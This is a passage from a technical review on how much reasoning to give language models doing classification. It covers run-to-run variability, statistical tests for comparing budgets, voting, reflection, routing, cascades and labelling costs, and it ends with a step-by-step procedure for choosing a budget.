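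Most of these models differ in more than reasoning, but two pairs are closely related. DeepSeek's reasoning model was 4.0 points more accurate than its ordinary model but less consistent, with 83% agreement across three runs compared with 95% for the ordinary model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was 3.4 points more accurate than Google's ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its agreement was 78% compared with 91%. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest agreement of the eight models, at 95.5%.

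The results for each code show where the instability comes from. The table gives averages in per cent, first for the four ordinary models and then for the four reasoning models.

| Diagnosis code | Accuracy | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (A41) | 76.4 → 83.9 | 87.8 → 89.2 |
| Disorders of blood fats (E78) | 66.3 → 77.6 | 87.3 → 93.3 |
| High blood pressure (I10) | 76.4 → 81.1 | 90.1 → 91.3 |
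| High blood pressure with heart and kidney disease (I13) | 76.7 → 74.8 | 84.7 → 73.4 |
| Heart attack (I21) | 87.2 → 86.5 | 92.8 → 95.0 |
| Chronic ischaemic heart disease (I25) | 92.3 → 93.4 | 94.9 → 97.8 |
| Place where an injury occurred (Y92) | 50.3 → 50.3 | 97.8 → 94.9 |
| Other medical care (Z51) | 57.3 → 67.0 | 88.8 → 79.0 |
| Long-term drug therapy (Z79) | 51.1 → 52.1 | 92.2 → 64.0 |
| Personal history of other diseases (Z87) | 50.6 → 47.6 | 91.3 → 59.0 |

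The reasoning models were more stable than the ordinary ones on five of the ten codes. They were less stable overall, nearly all because of codes I13, Z51, Z79 and Z87. On Z79 and Z87, both groups were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The ordinary models mostly scored this by answering "no" to almost everything, so their answers rarely changed. o3-mini did the same on both codes, with perfect agreement between runs and an F1 of zero. The other reasoning models answered "yes" more often, but with little success.

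A classifier can be consistent across runs and still be inaccurate. On the code "other medical care", DeepSeek's ordinary model gave the same answer in all three runs on 98.7% of summaries but was right on only 51%. Its reasoning model was less consistent, at 72.0%, but was right on 85%.

### Does variation grow with the budget?

Unlike the overall ICD-10 figures, more recent evidence suggests that labels vary more between runs when models reason less. Suzuki reran eight deployments at their lowest reasoning setting, which left almost no reasoning tokens, and the number of prompts whose labels changed between runs rose in seven of them. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the number rose from 14 to 42 of the 70 prompts through one service and from 18 to 43 through the other. These prompts contained up to 500,000 characters of technical documents, and a model that doesn't work through them may be closer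 to guessing. The test did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the more stable labels were also more accurate.

Outside classification, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran Qwen3-8B on 6,596 versions of arithmetic word problems, always taking the most probable token. Without reasoning, 2.2% of results switched between right and wrong across two runs, compared with 1.7% with reasoning. Atil and colleagues, however, found that longer outputs went with less stable answers. But they compared different tasks and models, so difficulty could explain both the longer outputs and the less stable answers.

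Reasoning can produce all of these results because it can move an item towards the borderline or away from it. If a model answers "no" every time without reasoning and half the time with it, the chance that two runs disagree rises from zero to 50%. If reasoning instead raises the probability of the usual label from 60% to 90%, that chance falls from 48% to 18%. None of these studies measured variation at increasing budgets, so it is unclear whether long reasoning is less stable than short reasoning. Researchers need to measure variation separately at every budget they compare.

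### Why repeats cannot replace items

Two kinds of chance affect an accuracy score: which items happen to be in the test, and which answers the model happens to give on them. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gets item i right in a single run. The between-item variance, V, is the variance of pᵢ across items. The within-item variance, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With n items and K runs of each, the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

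V/n + W/(nK).

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Reducing the first requires more items, because running the same 500 messages again doesn't show how the model would do on other messages.

For a single run, V + W equals A(1 − A), where A is the accuracy. A score of 85% on 500 items therefore has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, roughly 82% to 88%. Scores for a rare label are much less certain. Recall of 75% on a label with 40 items has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or 6.8 points, and an interval of about 62% to 88%.

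Two runs are enough to estimate W. If f is the share of items the model gets right in one run and wrong in the other, W is about f/2. Suppose f is 10%, so W is 0.05 and V is the remaining 0.0775. The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between two budgets tested on the same items, assuming the budget has the same effect on every item.

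| Design at each budget | One accuracy score | Difference between two budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 run | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| 500 items, 3 runs | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| 500 items, 5 runs | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| 500 items, 10 runs | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 1,500 items, 1 run | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Repeated runs barely improve the estimate of accuracy at a single reasoning budget. They help far more when comparing two budgets, because items that are hard at one are usually hard at the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out. In this example, detecting a true two-point gain 80% of the time takes about four runs at each budget, or one run on nearly 2,000 items. In practice, a larger budget helps on some items and hurts on others, which adds variance that repeats can't reduce, so this example needs at least four runs at each budget.

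Three to five runs are therefore a reasonable default for comparing budgets on a test of this size. Three runs remove two thirds of the within-item variance and five remove four fifths, but going from five to ten removes only another tenth. If labelled items are plentiful, the money is better spent on new items than on more runs. Alternating the budgets and spreading the runs over several days also helps keep an unannounced model update from affecting only one budget.

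A common mistake is to count repeated answers as if they were new items. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine models with five kinds of prompt, including chain-of-thought, on three samples of 500 contract questions. It reports 76.6% for GPT-4o-mini, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.0 points, which matches the formula for 7,500 independent answers. But there were at most 1,500 different questions, each answered five times, and 1,500 independent answers would give plus or minus 2.1 points. The correct interval is between the two. The three "seeds" change only which questions are sampled, so they don't show how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

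### Testing a difference on the same items

McNemar's test compares two budgets using only the items whose result changed. Suppose a model gets 425 of 500 items right at a small budget. At a larger budget, it gets 30 of the missed items right but misses 18 it had got right, for a total of 437. Accuracy rises from 85.0% to 87.4%. The other 452 items had the same result at both budgets, so they give no evidence about which budget is better.

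If the budget made no difference, each of the 48 changed items would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (30 − 18)² / 48 = 3.0,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. A split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time by chance, so the gain could be real but falls short of the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.1. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of items would give a p-value of about 0.27, which is why a paired test, such as the one Çelebi and Penczynski used, is better for comparing budgets. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, χ² would be 6.0 and p about 0.014.

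The 48 changes are 9.6% of the items. Two runs at the same budget could differ by that much, so each budget needs a repeat run.

The approximation above is unreliable when very few labels change, and an exact version of the test is better. Suzuki used the exact version to compare two services for Claude Haiku 4.5. One service changed labels on four prompts and the other on none, which gave a p-value of 0.125. Even when all the differences go the same way, at least six are needed for a p-value below 0.05.

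McNemar's test also requires one result per item at each budget. Adding up five runs of the example might give 150 gains and 90 losses, for a χ² of 15 and a p-value of about 0.0001, but this would count each item five times and make weak evidence look very strong. It is better to average each item's results over the runs and compare the averages.

### Intervals for F1

F1 is a ratio of counts, not an average over items, so the simple standard error does not apply. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the test set. For a test of 500 items, the software draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each item's true label together with the model's answers from every run at both budgets, then calculates the difference in F1 between the two budgets. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of those differences form the interval.

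Keeping an item's answers together matters for the same reason as in McNemar's test. If the software resampled items separately for each budget, the samples would differ in difficulty, which would usually make the interval for the difference between budgets too wide.

These intervals can be very wide for rare labels. In the first section's example, a model caught 6 of 10 unsafe messages and raised 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.545. The standard error of that F1 is about 0.13, so the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. If a label has only three items in the test, about 5% of the resamples contain none of them. Resampling each label separately avoids that problem but cannot make up for having so few items.

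Repeated runs of one model can also agree more on some labels than on others, which an overall figure hides. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* measured how well three runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agreed beyond chance on chest X-rays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the runs scored 0.92 for breathing tubes but 0.38 for feeding tubes.

*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) shows how to report variation between runs. It ran 18 combinations of model and prompt three times each on 428 software issues, including bug reports. For each combination, it measured how many issues got the same label every time, agreement between runs with bootstrap intervals, and the range of recall for each label. It also used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more runs,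 to check whether accuracy differed between runs. A non-significant result on this test does not mean that the labels were stable, because newly correct labels can offset newly wrong ones.

### Picking the best of several budgets

A researcher who tries five effort levels and reports the best score will usually overstate the gain. Suppose all five levels have the same true accuracy and the model's answers vary as in the table above. On a fixed set of 500 items, each level's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.2 points too high and 2.3 points above the lowest. If answers vary as much in a class of 40 items, the highest recall score will be about four points too high on average.

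Testing each level against a baseline has the same problem. With five independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 1%. This reduces the risk of mistaking a chance gain for a real one, but it doesn't correct the inflated score of the best level.

The solution is to choose the budget on one set of labelled items and measure its accuracy on another. The student screening study chose its two final model setups on one set of cases and then ran them on a holdout set. If the same items are used for choosing and measuring, more runs reduce the effect of chance in the model's answers, but the chosen budget may still suit those items better than new ones.

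Wang and Wang call it "G-hacking" to generate several outputs and keep only those that support a hypothesis. They consider the risk low in finance and accounting, partly because 97% of the statistical conclusions in their simulations were correct despite the variation. But those simulations used the lengths of summaries rather than labels, and did not select the most favourable run. They are therefore weak evidence that it is safe to choose the best of several reasoning budgets when it leads by only a point or two.

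## How should one choose a budget, and what else could the tokens buy?

The tokens in one long chain of reasoning could instead be used for several short runs, a review of the answer, worked examples in the prompt, or long reasoning on only the uncertain items. Few studies compare these options at the same token budget, and the most detailed comparison tested mathematics rather than classification.

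### Several short runs or one long one

Iacobacci and colleagues matched set-ups by total reasoning tokens, which is the number of calls times the budget per call. A total of 24,000 could be one run of 24,000 tokens or three runs of 8,000 with a majority vote. In their summary method, it could be three runs of 6,000 and a fourth call of 6,000 in which the model reads the three answers and writes a final one. Their reflection method uses three calls, in which the model answers, criticises its answer and then revises it.

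They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME mathematics contest, each with 30 problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models and contests from their published results.

| Set-up | 6,000 tokens in total | 12,000 | 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 46.7 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 38.3 | 43.9 | 54.4 |
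| Reflection, one round | 38.9 | 41.1 | 51.1 |
| Summary of three runs | – | – | 58.3 |
| Summary of five runs | 43.3 | 47.8 | 55.0 |

Summarizing three runs worked best at a total of 24,000 tokens, most clearly on Qwen3-8B, which solved 80.0% of the 2024 problems that way and 66.7% in one run. At 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, one long run beat every alternative on average, probably because contest problems need long working and each short run did less of it. Iacobacci and colleagues conclude that lengthening the reasoning is not the best use of compute, but their figures support this only at the largest total.

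The lead at 24,000 tokens is also small, at 11 more correct answers out of 180. Each budget was a minimum that a run could exceed, so equal total budgets may not mean equal token use.

Short runs should be less of a disadvantage in classification, where a few hundred tokens are usually enough to reach a label. Voting across runs then helps only if the model makes different mistakes in different runs.

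### What a vote can correct

Suppose there are two possible labels and a model picks the correct one with probability q in each run. A majority vote over three independent runs is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting raises a 70% chance of being correct to 78% but lowers a 40% chance to 35%, because it makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not it is right.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two runs over a labelled test set are enough to limit what voting can do. Let m be the accuracy of a single run and b the share of items that the model gets right in both runs. The accuracy of a three-run vote must then lie between

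b + 2(m − b)² / (1 − m) and 3b − 2b² / m.

Suppose a model is run twice on a test and gets 80% of items right both times, 10% right only once and 10% wrong both times, for an average accuracy of 85%. A majority vote of three runs would score between 83.3% and 89.4%, so voting could lose 1.7 points or gain 4.4. Liu proves that a gain is certain only if items the model gets right only once are more than twice as common as items it gets wrong both times. Here the two groups are the same size, so the developer would have to try voting to find out whether it helps.

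Liu's method was tested on two standard two-label tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. It separated the settings where voting helped from those with little to gain from it. The limits above don't account for sampling error in the test set, but Liu provides wider intervals that do.

Voting often fails on questions that are too hard for the model. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting hurt one small model on 56.6% of 198 graduate-level science questions and another on 65.7%. A classifier that applies the wrong standard for a label has the same problem, because it will repeat the error in most runs.

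Votes can also combine different models or prompts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a majority vote across models agreed better with individual human coders than the average model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. But *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that such votes rarely beat the best model in the group, and did so in only about 1% of combinations on TruthfulQA, a question-answering test. A developer with enough labelled items to identify the best model is therefore usually better off using that model alone. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), voting over reworded prompts made labels much more consistent, with little further gain after ten wordings, but the labels were not necessarily more correct.

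### A second look at the answer

Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues at Amazon (2025) compared longer reasoning with self-reflection, in which the model gets its own answer back and may revise it. Their paper *Finding the Sweet Spot*, written for a workshop at the KDD data-mining conference, tested both on four tasks, one of which was classifying 100 IMDB film reviews.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning was about as accurate on the reviews as one round of reflection, but slower and more expensive. Raising its token cap from 1,024 to 4,096 made little difference. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, gained the most from reflection, with one round raising its accuracy from 85% to 95%. That nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reflection, at an eighteenth of the cost. Two larger Nova models did not gain from reflection.

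With 100 reviews, each percentage point is one review, so only Nova Micro's gain is large enough to take seriously. Its starting score was low for this dataset, on which most models score about 95%, so the second pass may have corrected badly formatted answers as well as misjudged reviews.

The order changed on mathematics, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74% of problems directly, 86% after one round of reflection and 93% with the larger reasoning cap. Reflection lowered several models' scores on writing database queries, and Butler and colleagues suspect that it led the models to change correct queries. A model that reviews a label also has no new information unless the developer supplies some, such as a rule missing from the first prompt.

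Reflection has one cost advantage, because the service can store the text it has already processed and charge less for reading it again. In Butler and colleagues' test on database queries, this discount cut the cost of three rounds of reflection by up to 28%.

### Deciding item by item

A router is software that decides for each item whether the model should reason. Papers on routing often also report results for an oracle, a hypothetical router with access to the answer key. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) counts its oracle as correct on a question if any available method is correct, and warns that an oracle with many methods to choose from benefits from chance.

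Chance has a large effect even with two options. In the example above, an oracle choosing between two runs at the same budget would score 90%, because it fails only on the 10% of items that both runs get wrong. That is five points above a single run, even though the options don't differ in any way that a real router could exploit.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, report real and oracle results separately. Their router lets the model write 64 tokens and measures its uncertainty about each next token. If the uncertainty falls steadily, the router prompts the model to reason step by step. If it rises, the router usually prompts for a direct answer, and in intermediate cases it lets the model choose. Many of the test questions are multiple choice, but this is not a study of classification, as the 15 test sets cover mathematics, logic, science and common sense.

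The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, the system also generates a direct answer whenever the router has chosen something longer, then picks one of the two answers. The practical version uses the model's confidence to choose, and the oracle version uses the answer key.

| Model | Always direct | Always reasoning | Router alone | Router, practical pick | Router, oracle pick |
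|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7 | 60.2 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.3 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 78.5 |

The router alone used 27% to 46% fewer tokens than constant reasoning and was 0.8 to 3.9 points less accurate. The oracle added as much as 4.9 points. The practical version recovered 3% to 15% of the oracle's gain on three models and none of it on the fourth.

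Xia and colleagues also had the router choose once for each dataset. On the first three models, this was at least as accurate as choosing for each item (59.9%, 67.3% and 71.7%), and on two of them it used fewer tokens. A developer with a single labelling task may therefore lose little by choosing one setting for all items.

Other routers show a similar gap. *Select-then-Solve* (2026) tested a router that chose between direct answers and several ways of reasoning. GPT-5 scored 60.3% with direct answers, 64.2% with the trained router and 72.9% with an oracle. Averaged over four models, the router recovered 26% of the possible gain. *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls routing "a token-efficiency mechanism, not an accuracy one". *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) found that a router trained on mathematics could save tokens on science and coding questions, but would not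 necessarily improve accuracy. It also found that the router's threshold might need resetting for each dataset.

*When to Reason* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. Its router switched reasoning on or off by the type of question and raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from 48.3% to 58.6% with about half the tokens. The baseline averaged 1,722 tokens per question, so it evidently used reasoning too. Skipping some of that reasoning is unlikely to add ten points by itself, unless many of the baseline's long answers hit a token limit before they finished. The router had also been trained to recognise subjects from the same exam.

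Sometimes a router can gain little or nothing. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tried every available action on 1,689 questions about updated facts, and the oracle did exactly as well as a fixed one-line rule. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), picking the best set-up for each test in hindsight raised the overall score only from 0.776 to 0.796. Before building a router, one can measure how much it could gain by running both settings on a few hundred labelled items.

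### Escalating only the uncertain items

Routers may do poorly because they have to predict whether a model will succeed before it has tried. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) offers this explanation for its finding that 21 methods of choosing between models reached similar accuracy, far below the oracle. A cascade avoids the problem by first getting an answer that takes little compute and sending the item on only if that answer looks uncertain.

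*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested cascades on real classification tasks, including misinformation, politeness and political ideology. Each cascade first ran Jev, a cheap model that returns label probabilities instead of text, then sent items below a confidence threshold to a stronger model. The table shows accuracy on the median of 15 tasks.

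| Second model | Second model alone | Cascade | Cascade's cost relative to second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.8% | 67.4% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.2% | 63.9% | 27% |

The cascade with Haiku beat Haiku alone because the two models made different mistakes. Ibrahim and Zaki tried six thresholds, so a developer who must choose one in advance may do slightly worse. They also switched models instead of raising the reasoning budget, and a model that reasons for longer may repeat more of its original mistakes than a different model would.

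The method depends on the first model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. In classifying empathy in support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of items but right on only 38% of those, about the same as always giving the most common label. A cascade would have kept nearly all of those errors. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking confidence against a small labelled set for every new concept.

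Such a check can also correct the confidence scores. *UCCI* (2026) converted a small model's token probabilities into estimated error rates before deciding which items to escalate. On 75,000 live requests to find names and other entities in text, this method cut costs by 31% compared with using only the large model, with a micro-F1 of 0.91 (calculated from the pooled counts of all labels). In a cascade from direct answers to reasoning, the confidence score should come from the direct answer, because reasoning tends to push scores towards 0 or 1 even when the label is wrong.

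### What a million labels cost

The cost of extra reasoning per additional correct label is

t × p / g,

where t is the number of extra tokens per item, p the price per token and g the gain in accuracy as a proportion. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) lists prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, and $0.50 and $3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning tokens count as output. Suppose each of a million items takes 300 input tokens, including the instructions, and five output tokens for the label.

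| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | $325 | $165 |
| 750 reasoning tokens per item | $3,750 | $2,250 |
| Total with reasoning | $4,075 | $2,415 |
| Cost per additional correct label, for a gain of one point | 37.5 cents | 22.5 cents |

On a million items, a gain of one point is 10,000 more correct labels. Reasoning multiplies the bill by more than twelve, which on Haiku works out to 37.5 cents for each extra correct label. That may be worth paying to avoid a missed diagnosis, but not a misfiled news story. The price assumes that the gain is exactly one point. If the true gain could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8 points, the price is between 21 cents and $1.88.

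The next table compares the alternatives for Haiku. The last column gives the gain at which each option would cost the same 37.5 cents per additional correct label.

| Design | Extra cost over one direct answer | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples adding 600 input tokens | $600 | 0.16 points |
| Majority vote of three direct answers | $650 | 0.17 points |
| Reasoning on the least certain 20% of items | $815 | 0.22 points |
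| Reasoning on every item | $3,750 | 1.00 point |

The third row includes the cost of submitting those items twice. If the uncertain fifth contained all the items that reasoning would correct, this approach would gain the full point for about 8 cents per label. Worked examples are cheap because input tokens cost less than output tokens, and in the codebook study they often helped more than reasoning did. But they still add to the cost by lengthening the input, which rose from an average of 181 to 757 tokens for GPT-4o on a topic-labelling task in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026).

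Developers can also make direct answers cheaper by labelling several texts per request, as *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* recommends, so that the model processes the instructions only once per batch. A small classifier trained on labelled examples costs even less, at $7 to $11 per million topic labels in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared with $463 to $2,702 for prompting an LLM. The classifier may also be more accurate. In Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison, a trained classifier from a 2023 study beat the best 2026 model, prompted without examples, on 9 of 17 tasks. For a million items, paying people to label a few thousand and training a classifier on them may be a better use of money than any amount of reasoning.

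### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down what each label means, including the hard cases, and add worked examples. Have two people label a sample, and rewrite the definitions where they disagree. Changing the definitions later would make earlier budget tests out of date.

2. Divide the labelled items into a selection set and a final set, with enough of each rare label in both. Choose the measure that matters, such as recall at a fixed false positive rate, before running anything.

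3. On the selection set, run direct answers and two or three budgets, such as low, medium and high effort, with the same prompt. Leave enough room for every answer to finish, and repeat each setting three to five times.

4. For every item and run, log the label, the tokens spent and whether the answer finished.

5. Work out the smallest gain worth paying for. If reasoning costs 0.375 cents per item and a correct label is worth 50 cents, that gain is 0.75 points. Then take the smallest budget that the larger ones do not reliably beat, using a paired interval for the difference. An interval from −0.5 to +0.6 points rules out a worthwhile gain. One from −0.3 to +5.1 does not, and calls for more labelled items before the developer rejects the larger budget.

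6. Look at the remaining errors. If the model gets many items right in one run and wrong in another, try a vote. If it gives the same wrong label every time, go back to the definitions and examples. If most errors have low confidence, try a cascade.

7. Measure the chosen setting once on the final set. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) shows why, using a rule that stopped the reasoning early on graduate-level science questions. In all 175 splits of the data, some version of the rule stayed within one point of full accuracy on the selection part. On the rest of the data, the loss exceeded one point in 95 of them. A simple token cap, also tuned on the selection part, saved less (39% of the cost instead of 60%) but kept accuracy at 87.5%, against 88.3% for full reasoning and 85.7% for the early-stopping rule.

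8. Repeat the comparison when the model version changes.
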